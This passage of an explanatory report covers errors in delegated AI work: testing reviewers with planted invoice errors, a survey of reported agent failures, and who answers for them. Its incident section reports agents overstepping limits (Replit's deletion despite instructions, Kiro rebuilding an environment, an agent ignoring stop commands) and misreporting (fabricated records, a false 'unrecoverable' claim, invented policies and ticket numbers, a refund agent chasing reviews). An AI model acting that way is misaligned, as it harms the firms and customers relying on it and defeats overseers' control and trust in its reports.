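The invoice firm could find out much of this itself by planting errors in its own work. Each month, it would add 20 false invoices to the 1,000 real ones, with errors such as a misread amount, a changed bank account, a duplicate or a missing credit note. The payment software would use a hidden list to block payment of the false invoices. The clerks would know about the programme but not which invoices were false. If the firm added many more than 20 a month, the clerks would see errors unusually often and might check more carefully than usual.

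For each planted error, the firm would record whether the clerk, the fixed rules and the second model caught it, with each of them reviewing it separately. The results for a clerk and a model might look like this after five months:

| Illustrative results for 100 planted errors | Model caught it | Model missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk caught it | 50 | 10 |
| Clerk missed it | 30 | 10 |

Here the model catches 80% of the errors, the clerk catches 60%, and together they catch 90%. They would catch 92% if their misses were independent, so their misses overlap only slightly more than they would by chance, and the clerk's work is useful. If the clerk had caught only one of the 20 errors that the model missed, the firm could give the clerk a different task, such as phoning suppliers about changed bank accounts.

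With 100 planted errors, the margin of error on an 80% catch rate is about eight percentage points either way. The firm should also record how many correct invoices each reviewer flags, because a reviewer who flags every invoice will catch every error.

The firm could also use planted errors to test improvements, such as smaller batches. It could randomly assign each clerk's sessions to batches of 25 or 100 invoices and compare the catch rates. If the true rates were 80% and 60%, about 80 planted errors in each group would usually be enough to show the difference. Planting all 160 would take eight months at 20 a month.

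Planted errors may be easier or harder to find than real ones, so the firm could also estimate how many real errors its reviewers miss. If the clerk finds $a$ real errors, the model finds $b$, and they have $c$ in common, the total number is about $ab/c$, as long as the clerk and the model miss errors independently. For example, if the clerk finds 60, the model finds 70, and they have 50 in common, the estimated total is 84. Together they have found 80, so about four remain.

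This estimate is too low when the reviewers tend to miss the same errors. In Anthropic's experiment, where the true total is known, the testers caught 143 dangerous commands and the automatic check caught 937, including 137 that the testers also caught. The formula gives a total of 978, which would mean 35 got past both. The true total was 1,053, so 110 got past both. The invoice firm should therefore treat its estimate of four remaining errors as a minimum and use the planted errors to judge how much higher the true number might be.

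## What went wrong in reported business failures

Most of the reported failures began with one error that a system could act on immediately. The system either did something destructive or repeated the same mistake many times before anyone stopped it. None of the cases is clearly a long chain of small, unrelated errors. This favours limiting the authority given to AI systems, but the evidence is weak. Several well-known cases are anonymous stories from people whose employers sell related products, and slow damage to records may never reach the press.

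### Deleted data

In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building a software prototype with an AI agent on the coding platform Replit. According to Huang's *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (2026), a student essay that draws on reporting by Fortune, the agent performed well enough for eight days, then deleted 1,206 records about company executives on the ninth. It also made up 4,000 user records and told Lemkin that he could not recover the lost data. He could in fact recover it by rolling the database back manually, according to SyzygySys' *The Governance Gap* (2026), a vendor's paper.

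Lemkin had told the agent not to change anything, but no control outside the model enforced that instruction. Replit's chief executive apologised publicly, and the company began to separate test data from live data automatically. This is one of the better-supported cases because Lemkin's account and the company's response agree. The lasting loss was apparently small because the data could be restored.

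In the Replit incident, the deletion alone was enough to remove the data, and it would have been prevented if the database had blocked that one command, however many steps came before. The best argument for treating the incident as a chain of errors is Huang's, which blames a series of individually plausible operations that nobody challenged. On this view, someone could read 47 approvals in a log without seeing where they were leading.

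In late 2025, Amazon's coding tool Kiro was supposed to fix a minor bug in Cost Explorer, which shows customers of Amazon's cloud business what they are spending. SyzygySys reports that the tool instead deleted the whole environment and rebuilt it, causing a 13-hour outage that affected mainland China. Amazon called this "user error, not AI error", because the engineer had overly broad permissions and the tool inherited them.

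Amazon's explanation is consistent with the press reports. The tool chose a drastic repair, and the permissions allowed it. Amazon later required a person to authorise critical changes to live systems, which suggests it thought the old arrangement had given too much authority to a person or to the tool. SyzygySys, which argues for tighter limits on agents, reports these events second-hand.

*Amazon's AI Agent Incident Highlights Critical Risks of Unsupervised Automation in Retail*, from gentic.news, describes another Amazon case, a six-hour outage of the company's retail checkout. It relays a statement in which Amazon attributed the problem to an engineer who followed an AI's advice, which came from an outdated internal wiki. If that is right, having a person between the AI and the system didn't help, because the engineer had no better information than the AI. However, gentic.news is a weak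 source for the cause of an outage.

Backups may not help if the agent can delete them too. SureBright, another vendor, writes on its blog that in April 2026 a coding agent deleted a company's live database and every backup in under nine seconds. A vendor's blog is not enough to confirm this, but the story shows why it matters that Lemkin could still restore his data.

### One mistake, thousands of customers

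An employee at a large American retailer used AI to automate emails to customers. A mistake in the instructions led the system to send false refund and cancellation messages to more than 18,000 people in under six hours. Thousands of service requests followed. A cap of 100 messages an hour would have limited the false messages to fewer than 600 people.

At an American consumer electronics company, a marketing employee used AI to set and publish prices. Because of a faulty prompt, the AI listed a flagship device at an 85% discount for three hours, and more than 700 customers placed orders before the company corrected the price. Customer service then spent weeks dealing with the consequences. Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?*, which describes both cases, gives no financial loss for either. As an illustration, honouring 700 orders for a device that normally costs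 €500 would mean giving up €297,500 in revenue.

The errors spread in different ways. The retailer's system sent out a new false message each time. The electronics company's system may have entered just one wrong price, after which ordinary shop software, working correctly, could undercharge for every order. A rule that holds unusually large price changes for approval would probably have stopped the discount. The invoice agent causes a similar problem when it overwrites a supplier's bank details in March and the wrong details are used again in April.

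Both stories come from Leeron Walter, a vice president at Teramind, who told them to Bloomberg. *AI gây sự cố, ai phải chịu trách nhiệm?*, a Vietnamese article in Báo Hà Tĩnh, repeats them but adds no evidence. Teramind sells software for monitoring employees, and each story involves an employee whose mistake nobody noticed in time. The stories may well be true, but an outsider cannot check them without knowing which companies were involved.

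In April 2025, an AI customer-support agent at the programming company Cursor told users that a licence worked on only one device. Fortune (2026) reports that the agent had invented the policy. Customers cancelled subscriptions and complained on Hacker News, an online forum, and the company had to explain that no such rule existed. Like Air Canada with its chatbot, Cursor had let the agent state policy to customers without checking its answer against the company's actual rules.

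### Feedback that made the error worse

Two more anonymous cases come from Barbara Booth's article for the American broadcaster CNBC. The Romanian news site Știrile ProTV and Virtuwise's *The Quiet Catastrophe* summarise the article.

In one reported case, a drinks maker put new holiday labels on its cans. Its AI system didn't recognise them, treated them as a sign of an error and kept ordering more production. The company ended up with hundreds of thousands of surplus cans. If each new batch carried the same labels, making more cans could not have cleared the apparent error, and the system would have kept ordering until somebody intervened. A fixed limit on production orders, based on expected sales, would have capped the surplus.

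The source is John Bruggeman, head of information security at the IT services company CBTS. Știrile ProTV gives no company name, date or financial loss. It also doesn't say what kind of AI was involved, and older image-recognition software could have made the same mistake.

The other case comes from IBM, which found a customer-service agent approving refunds outside the company's policy. The agent had received good reviews for such decisions and began to seek good reviews instead of following the policy. A language model doesn't change by itself after each customer, so the reviews must have influenced later decisions some other way, such as through the agent's memory, its instructions or further training. Știrile ProTV doesn't explain how this happened or say how much money the company lost.

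The refund case comes closest to showing how errors build up slowly. A single improper refund costs little, and customers who receive money they aren't owed have no reason to complain. The company's review scores would have improved while it lost money. If the refund software had enforced the policy, the agent could not have given improper refunds to get good reviews.

### Starbucks and Amazon's product listings

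In 2026 Starbucks withdrew an AI tool that had counted stock in its cafés for about nine months. The Next Web puts the number of cafés at 11,300. SAN's *Is the AI hangover finally happening, or is something else going on?* reports workers' complaints that the tool confused oat milk with whole milk and sometimes missed items. Vidal, writing for the data company Bigeye, points to changing packaging and seasonal products as problems for the tool, and notes that it failed to identify a bottle of peppermint syrup even in Starbucks' own promotional video.

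Starbucks confirmed the withdrawal but gave more than one reason. FullStack quotes a statement that the company wanted to standardise counting, while The Next Web quotes a spokesperson as saying "when it fell short, we listened to feedback and changed course". Starbucks doesn't appear to have disclosed what the wrong counts cost. Regular comparisons with hand counts before the tool reached every café would have shown how often it was wrong.

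This is the best-confirmed example of many small errors in records. It lasted months instead of hours, even though baristas could compare the count with the milk in front of them, a check that an accountant who sees only the ledger cannot make.

Wrong records can look like good news. Around Christmas 2025 Sarah Burzio, who runs a stationery business, noticed orders from strange email addresses. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon AI Tool Offers Merchants’ Products Without Their Consent* (2026) reports that Amazon had copied her products into its own shop and was buying from her on behalf of its customers. She didn't worry at first because she was gaining sales, but then customers began to complain. An experimental AI tool had generated the listings, and they didn't always match the products. If Amazon had asked merchants to approve the listings first, the people who knew the products best would have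 checked them.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Ordinary software can fail in the same way. On 1 August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the failure in an October 2013 order, in far more detail than is available for any of the AI cases.

Knight had delegated the routing of customers' share orders to a program running on eight servers. A technician installed new code on seven of them and missed the eighth. The new code reused a switch that had once activated an old function, so orders reaching the eighth server started the old function. That function should have stopped once it had bought or sold enough shares, but in 2005 Knight had moved the code that kept count and had not retested the function. The system made more than four million trades from 212 customer orders.

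The program sent 97 internal emails mentioning the fault before the market opened, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. Staff then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which spread the fault to all eight.

The Knight case supports both explanations, because people made separate mistakes over several years and the program then repeated one fault at very high speed. A second technician might have noticed the missing installation, but a limit on the firm's total exposure would have capped the loss whatever the cause. The account that collected the unwanted trades had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to the software that sent the orders.

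### The cases by type of growth

| How the error grew | Case | How it came to light | Reported damage | Control that was missing | Quality of the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardly at all: one destructive action | Replit | The user noticed | 1,206 records, later recovered | Separate live data | User's account and company apology |
| | Amazon's Cost Explorer | The service failed | 13-hour outage | Narrower permissions | Company statement, relayed second-hand |
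| Through later steps of one job | No clear case | | | | |
| Through stored records | Electronics price | Not stated | Over 700 orders at 85% off | Hold on large price changes | Anonymous; one vendor |
| | Starbucks stock counts | Staff complained | Not disclosed | Comparison with hand counts | Company confirmed the withdrawal |
| | Amazon's product listings | Customers complained | Not disclosed | Merchant approval | Named merchant |
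| Through repetition | Retailer's emails | Not stated | Over 18,000 false messages | Cap on messages per hour | Anonymous; one vendor |
| | Cursor's invented policy | Customers complained | Cancelled subscriptions | Check against actual policy | Named company, which corrected the error |
| | Drinks maker | Not stated | Hundreds of thousands of surplus cans | Limit on production orders | Anonymous; one consultant |
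| | Refund agent | IBM found it | Not stated | Policy enforced in software | Anonymous; one vendor |
| | Knight Capital (ordinary software) | Staff saw the trades | Over $460 million | Limit on total exposure | Regulator's order |
| From one agent to another | No clear case | | | | |

Some cases could fit in more than one row. For example, the refund agent's reviews may have worked as a kind of stored record. The table omits the checkout outage because the evidence for its cause is too weak, although an error passing from a wiki to an AI and then to an engineer resembles one passing between agents.

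The two empty rows are weak evidence that such failures are rare. Few companies have used coordinated agents at scale, so few could have suffered a large failure between agents. And when an early mistake ruins a long job, the firm may throw the result away and start again, which is unlikely to make the news.

### Failures that nobody reports

People report the failures they can see. Fortune notes that when customers deal directly with an AI agent, failure is "immediate and visible". An error in a background system may go unnoticed for months. For example, if the system overpays a supplier, the supplier may never mention the overpayment.

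Suppose companies have 1,000 sudden failures and 1,000 slow ones in a year, and they discover 90% of the sudden ones and 20% of the slow ones. If 5% of the discovered sudden failures and 1% of the discovered slow ones become public, the press has 45 sudden failures and two slow ones to write about. In this illustrative example, 96% of published cases could be sudden even though both kinds are equally common.

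Having an audience also helps a customer get an error noticed. CX Foundation (2026) describes how Facebook's support agent invented a ticket number for Daniel Fisk Bennett, who had spent days trying to change the name of his page. Most people who receive a false ticket number probably keep waiting, but Bennett has a YouTube channel with more than 140,000 followers, and a television station reported his complaint.

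SAN reports that after the technology site CNET admitted to using AI for articles, its editors checked all of them and found incorrect information in more than half. Readers and editors had evidently noticed only some of the errors before this review.

Companies may also keep serious failures to themselves. Estado de Minas' *Executivos de TI esperam responder por falhas de agentes de IA* (2026) reports on a survey of 1,001 American IT leaders for the software vendor Workato. More than a third expected their organisation to try to resolve a serious incident involving an AI agent quietly. The question was hypothetical, so the share of companies that actually do this could be higher or lower.

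Surveys can reach companies that never speak publicly, but they count only the errors that somebody noticed. Help Net Security's *Most pros have seen AI hallucinations in IT operations* (2026) describes a survey of 1,500 IT professionals for the software company Ivanti, in which 16% reported AI errors reaching live systems. Another 52% said their team had caught the errors before that happened, though some of these teams may have missed others. Help Net Security's *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (2026) reports that more than half of the 2,050 respondents to a survey by Splunk, which sells monitoring software, had no way to measure whether their agents were right.

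Other surveys give very different figures because they measure different things. A Harris poll of 685 technology chiefs for the AI vendor Dataiku found that 31% had seen an agent break company rules and harm the business or its customers. Wprost's *AI-Agent sprawl* gives 53% for Britain alone. The security vendor Trellix found that 95% of companies had linked an AI agent or other autonomous system to an insider incident within a year, but that figure includes any link, however minor the incident, according to Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (2026).

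Respondents to Trellix's survey also estimated that detecting an insider incident takes about seven hours. At the retailer's pace, more than 21,000 false messages would go out in that time. The seven-hour estimate is probably too low for errors in general, because it leaves out incidents that nobody has found yet.

Of these surveys, IBM's poll of 2,000 technology executives comes closest to measuring chains of errors. ITPro's *CIOs and CTOs are making high-stakes decisions with incomplete information* reports an average of 54 agent incidents per organisation last year, of which 17%, or about nine, were severe. It also reports that 33% caused cascading system failures, which means about three per organisation if the 33% is a share of severe incidents, or about 18 if it is a share of all incidents. Some of these failures may have involved only one mistake, because a single wrong deletion can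 bring down several systems.

Experiments don't have the same selection problem. In DELEGATE-52, software scored every document, whether or not a person would have noticed the damage, and a few large failures still caused most of the loss. This makes it more plausible that the pattern in the press is partly real. But the experiment measured damage to documents, and a company could lose much more money from a small error in a bank account number than from a large gap in meeting notes.

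### What incident reports would need to record

Suppose the invoice firm loses €20,000 twice, once when the agent sends a single payment to the wrong account and once through 40 unrelated errors of €500 each. A €5,000 payment limit would have blocked the first loss, but only greater accuracy or more checking would have reduced the second. If an incident report gives only the total, the firm cannot tell from it which control it needs.

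A useful report would contain:

- the task and the number of similar tasks the agent completed in the same period;
- the first wrong step, any later steps that relied on it and any separate errors;
- the permissions the agent used, and any limits or approvals it passed;
- the times at which the error began, somebody noticed it and somebody stopped it;
- the number of cases affected, the money lost and the share recovered;
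- who or what found the error, including errors caught before they did harm.

The number of completed tasks matters because five failures in 1,000 tasks call for a different decision than five in a million. Recording each error separately would show whether the damage came from many mistakes or from one with many consequences. Recording errors that were caught early would show which controls work, since the news rarely covers failures that were prevented.

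Many firms could not fully reconstruct what an AI agent did wrong. Wprost reports that only 49% of British firms in a Harris poll could reconstruct the actions of an agent that had broken rules. Dayanand reports in *AI agents run companies, but do data chiefs actually trust them?* that almost 95% of data chiefs in an earlier Harris survey for Dataiku said they could not trace agents' decisions from start to finish for a regulator. Dataiku sells tools for governing AI, so it benefits when firms worry about this, but firms without complete logs would still have to guess at the first wrong step.

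Reports would also have to reach someone who can compare them across companies. Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents, but only those involving high-risk systems, so it doesn't cover routine invoice processing. SyzygySys argues that the draft guidelines on this requirement are also a poor fit for autonomous agents. A voluntary scheme could cover more kinds of work, but firms that prefer to settle incidents quietly would join only if their reports were kept confidential.

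Even a perfect reporting scheme would miss errors that nobody has discovered, so firms would need to check a random sample of old records, including ones that look normal, against the original documents. As with new invoices, a sample of 300 would very probably contain at least one error if 1% or more of the records were wrong. The invoice firm could check that many in 15 hours.

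## Who answers for an error in delegated work?

When a firm finds a wrong payment in its old records, somebody has to compensate any outsiders the payment harmed. The law determines who owes that compensation, and it is usually the firm. Somebody inside the firm also has to explain the error, correct the records and change the workflow that caused it. Firms can largely choose who this is, but many have not chosen anyone.

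### What managers say

Knowledge at Wharton's *2026 AI Adoption Report* (2026) presents a survey of American companies published in October 2026 by the Wharton School at the University of Pennsylvania and the market research firm GBK Collective. Entrepreneur reports that when more than 1,000 business leaders were asked who is responsible for a consequential AI error, about a quarter named the employee using the agent, another quarter that employee's manager, and a similar share the company's risk team. About 10% named the vendor, and roughly as many were unsure.

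The question covers very different errors, which may explain part of the split. A careless instruction, an overly broad permission and a software defect can all lead to a wrong payment, and a respondent might reasonably blame a different person for each. But according to Báo Hà Tĩnh, Jeremy Korst, who co-led the study, told Bloomberg that when he asks senior executives who is accountable, they most often reply that they have never thought about it.

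In the same survey, 48% of managers said that AI does the work but a person approves it before it takes effect. Another 35% use AI only for suggestions or drafts, and 17% let it act alone, with monitoring or sample checks. In most of these firms, a person sees the output first, which may be why about half of the leaders named an employee or a manager as answerable for errors.

Other surveys found similar confusion. *Companies are spending trillions on AI* (Gerut, 2026) reports that only 34% of top executives thought it was consistently clear who makes decisions about AI in their company, compared with 53% of board members. A third of the 2,025 office workers surveyed in 2025 by the software company Asana didn't know who to contact about an AI problem, according to ITPro's *How the rise of the AI ‘agent boss’ is reshaping accountability*.

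An IBM survey of more than 3,000 business leaders in Europe, the Middle East and Africa seems to contradict this. TechRadar's *UK businesses are more excited about AI than ever before* reports that 98% of executives had formally assigned responsibility for AI risk at board level. Both results can be true, because a board member may be responsible for AI risk in general while nobody in the accounts department knows who answers for a payment to the wrong courier.

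### The case for each answer

The best argument for holding the employee responsible is that the employee is closest to the work. A clerk who runs the invoice agent writes its daily instructions, knows the suppliers and may be the first to see that something looks odd. A clerk who doesn't have to answer for the result has less reason to check it. At the retailer that sent 18,000 false emails, the error began with an employee's instructions.

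The manager decides how much work the employee gets and how much time there is to check it. An employee cannot slow the agent down if the manager has promised the finance director that it will clear the backlog by Friday. But a manager may not know that an employee has connected an agent to the mail system.

A risk team sees many workflows, so it can notice when three departments have the same faulty permission. It also has no monthly target for invoices processed. But it rarely sees an individual invoice. If it takes all the blame for errors, the accounts department has less reason to be careful, and the risk team might refuse every request to use an agent.

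Often only the vendor can repair a defect in the software, and a single repair protects all its customers, but the vendor may not know what those customers let the agent do. Jerry Caviston, who runs the software company Archive360, argues in ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?* that a company cannot give an agent access to its systems and then blame the vendor when something goes wrong. He is a vendor himself, but his argument is sound for permissions that the customer chose. It is much weaker if the agent exceeded a limit that the vendor had promised to enforce.

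All four answers can be unfair to a person who had no time or power to prevent the error. Suppose the invoice firm gives a clerk ten hours a month to approve 1,000 payments. That leaves 36 seconds for each, but a proper check takes three minutes. If the clerk misses a wrong account number, the person who set the ten-hour limit is more responsible for the error than the clerk is.

People don't necessarily assign blame this way. Accounting Today's *Who is ultimately responsible for an organization's AI* describes research on serious mistakes for which two parties shared responsibility. Participants blamed a person more when the other party was an AI than when it was another person, and they judged themselves the same way. Another paper found that people blame the human more when the system merely has a manual mode. People may similarly blame a clerk who has an approval button, even if the clerk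 never had a realistic chance to use it well.

A better rule is to hold people responsible for what they could control. Donna Wilczek of Basware, which sells invoice software, told ITPro that accountability follows "ownership of the process, not proximity to the mistake". In her view, an executive who approves an agent's role answers for the design of that role, and an employee who reviews one exception answers only for the decision they could really make.

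Applied to the March error, in which the agent overwrote a supplier's bank details, the rule gives several answers:

| What the firm finds | Who should answer for it |
|---|---|
| The agent's login allowed it to change bank details | The manager who approved that permission |
| The login should have blocked the change, but the vendor's software ignored the setting | The vendor |
| The approval screen showed the recent change, and the clerk had time to read it | The clerk |
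| The screen did not show the change | The person who designed the approval step |
| The risk team had tested this permission and declared it safe | The risk team, for the test |

More than one row may apply. The rule doesn't excuse everyone who is busy. A clerk who knows that 36 seconds is too short should tell the manager, if the firm lets clerks object without punishing them. The manager then has to choose between allowing more time, reducing the number of payments and accepting a risk that the manager now knows about.

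### Liability to people outside the firm

A customer or supplier who loses money doesn't need to know which employee made the mistake. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, Canada, considered wrong advice from the airline's chatbot. The chatbot had told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a full-price ticket and apply for the lower bereavement fare afterwards, but the airline's policy required him to apply before travelling.

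Collard (2026), in *AI acts like an employee*, writes that an airline claimed its chatbot was a separate entity. The tribunal said the airline's argument amounted to this, and rejected it. It held that the airline owed the customer a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The airline pointed out that the chatbot's answer had linked to the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should trust one part of a website more than another. The airline had to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

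The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it concerns wrong information rather than an action such as a payment. But it fits a wider legal trend. A report by the publisher Global Legal Insights, quoted in IT Brew's *Who's accountable when there's an AI disaster?* (2025), concludes that regulators and courts consistently hold human decision-makers ultimately responsible, even when the AI is autonomous.

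California has put part of this principle into law with AB 316, in force since January 2026. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This doesn't make every user of AI liable for every error, because a defendant can still dispute that the AI caused the harm, argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or present evidence that someone else was partly at fault.

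The invoice firm would often have to bear the loss even without such a statute. If its agent sends €14,500 to the wrong company, the firm normally still owes that amount to the right supplier. It can try to recover the money from the recipient, or claim against the vendor if the software didn't meet the terms of their contract, but the supplier doesn't have to wait for either.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive mainly concerns manufacturers, and it explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. EU countries must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if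 the manufacturer refuses.

The directive would rarely help with a wrong payment. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property or the loss of data, with exceptions for property and data in professional use. It doesn't cover purely financial losses. The invoice firm would have to rely on its contract with the vendor, which may cap what the vendor owes. The firm should check the contract for a cap before it connects the agent to the bank.

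Singapore's 2026 framework for agentic AI, the IMDA guide introduced earlier, is voluntary and creates no new right to compensation. It is more useful for dividing responsibilities inside the organisation. It recommends allocating them among senior decision-makers, product teams, cybersecurity staff and users, and defining outside suppliers' duties in contracts.

When a court orders a firm to pay for an error, it doesn't settle who inside the firm should answer for it. Air Canada owed its customer the same amount for its chatbot's error whether an employee had given the chatbot an outdated policy or a manager had launched it without testing, but to prevent the next error, the airline would need to know which had happened.

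### Responsibility along a chain of agents

The cause of an error is harder to find when one agent passes work to another. In February 2026, three researchers at Google DeepMind published *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a detailed proposal for such chains. The proposal is an untested framework, so it offers no evidence that firms following it would have fewer errors.

The framework starts from how people delegate. A manager who gives an employee a task usually transfers both the authority to do it and responsibility for doing it well. An AI agent can receive only the authority. The researchers warn that unless something else links responsibility to that authority, it becomes unclear who is morally or legally at fault for an error.

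In management theory, the "zone of indifference" is the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking about them. Today's AI models have a wide zone because they generally comply with any request that doesn't clearly break a safety rule. In a chain of three agents, each can pass on a slightly wrong instruction without questioning it.

For example, the invoice firm's manager might ask the first agent to pay all overdue invoices. That agent asks a second for a list of invoices past their due date, and a third pays everything on the list. Each agent has followed its instructions, but the firm has paid two invoices that it is disputing. The researchers would have agents recognise ambiguous requests and question them or ask a person. This depends on the agents noticing the ambiguity, and the second agent may have no information about the disputes.

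People can also feel less responsible for a task when they share it, so three people can provide less protection than one. As an illustration, suppose one clerk knows that nobody else will check the payments and checks 90% of them, so 10% go out unchecked. If the firm adds two clerks, and each of the three checks only a random half because they expect the others to do the rest, 12.5% go out unchecked.

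The framework's main safeguard, which the researchers call "contract-first decomposition", is to decide how to verify the work before delegating it. If the result of a task is too subjective, costly or complex to check, the delegating party keeps splitting the task until an available test can check each part. It can also reserve some parts for people. In the invoice job, a program can verify that a total is correct, but an accountant may still have to decide whether a new roof counts as a repair, however finely the firm splits the task. Splitting also has drawbacks, as Santos found when five agents did no better on a tax job than two or three.

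The agreement also sets in advance how often the agent reports its progress and whether the delegating party or an outside monitor inspects the data directly. If the raw logs contain private information, a trusted service could confirm progress without revealing them. If the agent exceeds its budget, fails an intermediate check or stops responding, the delegating party looks for the cause and may give the task to another agent.

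Tasks that nobody can undo, such as a financial trade or an email to an outsider, need stricter limits on passing on liability, called "liability firebreaks". For example, the invoice firm could bar agents from passing on their authority to pay. The framework also allows for tasks that are too short, predictable and unimportant to justify all this negotiation. A firm whose agents only sort incoming mail could reasonably skip most of it.

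### Who does what at the invoice firm

Daria Hvizdalova of the automation company Make told ITPro that an AI workflow shouldn't run unless it has a named owner. According to the same article, the owner also needs the authority to change or suspend the workflow. Without that authority, the owner would take the blame for errors but have no power to fix the workflow that caused them.

The invoice firm could divide the responsibility like this:

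| Role | Person | Answers for | Needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workflow owner | Head of accounts payable | The agent's instructions, its error rate and repairs after an error | Power to change or suspend the workflow, and a budget for checks |
| Approver of wider authority | Finance manager | Each new permission or higher limit | Test results, including the number of cases |
| Payment reviewer | Clerk on duty | The payments the clerk approves | Three minutes for each, the scan and the right to refuse |
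| Person who can stop the agent | Workflow owner or finance manager, with a deputy outside office hours | Acting on an alert | Control of the agent's login and the payment queue |
| Technical administrator | IT | Permissions that match what the finance manager approved | A written copy of each approval |
| Independent tester | Risk team | Testing whether the controls work | Access to the logs and permission to plant errors |

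The owner should not be the only person to approve wider authority, because they probably also have a target for invoices processed. The finance manager is less directly responsible for that target and can ask how many cases the evidence covers.

This arrangement resembles one that Nathan Olson of the accounting firm Baker Tilly described to IT Brew, in which the business team answers for the output and its review, IT for the safe use of the tools, and legal and risk teams for compliance. His division is a good start, but the business team is still a group, and in a department of 12, each person can assume that a colleague is reading the alerts.

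The number of workflows each person owns also matters. *Intelligent AI Delegation* raises this as a question of "span of control", the number of workers one manager can supervise effectively. If the head of accounts payable needs five hours a month to supervise each workflow properly and has 20 hours available, that person can own four. If the firm assigns ten, six will have a named owner who has no time to supervise them.

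Telling an agent to stop may not work. Huang describes a researcher at Meta whose agent began deleting her emails in bulk and continued despite several stop commands from her phone, until she shut down the process herself.

### What the audit trail should contain

An audit trail is a record of what an agent did, on what information and under whose authority. The step-by-step log described earlier covers the agent's inputs, outputs and model version, and is enough to find many technical faults. To find out who should answer for a payment, the firm also needs to record:

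- the task that a person authorised, in that person's words, with any limit on the amount;
- the permission that the agent used, who granted it and when it expires;
- the supplier's bank details as they stood at the time, and who last changed them;
- what the approval screen showed, who approved the payment and how long that took;
- each handover to another agent, with the instruction and data passed on;
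- every alert, refusal or attempt to stop the agent, and who responded.

The original task matters because, as Huang points out, people authorise a task in ordinary language, while software grants permission only for single operations. In the overdue invoices example, a log of approved operations would show a valid list and valid payments. A reviewer would need the manager's original words to see that nobody had said what to do about disputed invoices.

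A record of what the clerk saw when reviewing a payment protects both the clerk and the firm. It can show that the screen left out a recent change of bank account, or that the clerk approved the payment in four seconds although the screen showed the change. The agent should not be able to edit any of these records.

Ramil and colleagues propose using cryptography to make part of the trail tamper-resistant. Their design ties each agent to a responsible person, whose digital signature grants it limited authority for a limited time. This is meant to stop that person from later denying responsibility for what the agent did. The design also records a fingerprint of the AI model, which would help the invoice firm check whether a vendor had replaced the model before an error. However, a signature proves only that the finance manager granted the authority, not that the manager read the test results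 first.

### Does clear ownership reduce errors?

Errors plausibly become rarer when somebody has to answer for them, but direct evidence from firms is scarce. In the Wharton survey, 58% of organisations with a chief AI officer reported strong returns on AI, compared with 24% of those that had given the job to an existing executive, according to Business Wire's *Strong ROI for AI Nearly 3X More Common When Companies Measure Growth* (2026). The returns are self-reported, and the correlation may arise because companies that spend heavily on AI are more likely both to appoint such an officer and to earn strong returns. The figures also don't measure how many errors the companies made.

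In an experiment led by Emma Wiles of Boston University, 1,261 managers had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with planted errors, according to SUCCESS's *Why Treating AI Like an Employee Backfires at Work* (2026). The researchers told one group that an AI tool had produced the documents, another that a colleague named Alex had, and a third that an AI team member named Alex-3 had. They counted 813 responses as reliable.

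Across all participants, it made little difference whether the AI was labelled a team member or a tool. But managers whose companies already treat AI as an employee checked the team member's work 16% less intensively than the tool's, and relied more on other people to catch errors. This fits the idea that people check less when responsibility seems to lie elsewhere. The support is weak because the effect appeared only in a subgroup, and companies that treat AI as an employee may differ from others in many ways. The experiment also varied what managers believed about the author of the work, but did not vary whether they would have to answer for errors.

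The same experiment also suggests that ownership may not achieve much without resources. In the control group, 98% of managers asked for an additional review when it was free, but only 45% did when it carried a cost. If the invoice firm charges each extra check to the workflow owner's budget, the owner may ask for fewer.

A better study would randomly assign similar workflows to three groups, with the same agent and automatic checks in each. In the first, a department would share responsibility. In the second, each workflow would have a named owner with no extra time or authority. In the third, the owner would also have time for checks and the authority to change or stop the workflow. The comparison would show whether naming an owner helps on its own or whether the benefit comes from the time and authority.

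Such a study would have to be large. If 20% of planted errors got through under shared responsibility and 15% with a named owner, the researchers would need about 900 planted errors per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That assumes that the errors are independent, but errors in one workflow meet the same staff and software. Suppose each workflow receives 60 planted errors over three months, with a correlation of 0.05 between the results for any two errors in the same workflow. The required number then rises by a factor of

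$$1 + (60-1)\times 0.05 = 3.95,$$

which means about 60 workflows per group, or 180 in total. The invoice firm could not run this study alone, but a large company or a software vendor with many customers could.

Many companies would also need to start measuring errors. Among leaders in the Wharton survey whose departments measure returns on AI, only 37% track reductions in error rates, according to Business Today's *AI budgets are rising, but costs are becoming a bigger problem*.

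The researchers should plant errors rather than rely on the ones owners report, because they then know how many there are to find. An owner who expects blame has a reason to keep quiet, so the number of reported errors could fall while the real number stayed the same. The reported number could also rise because a conscientious owner looks harder.
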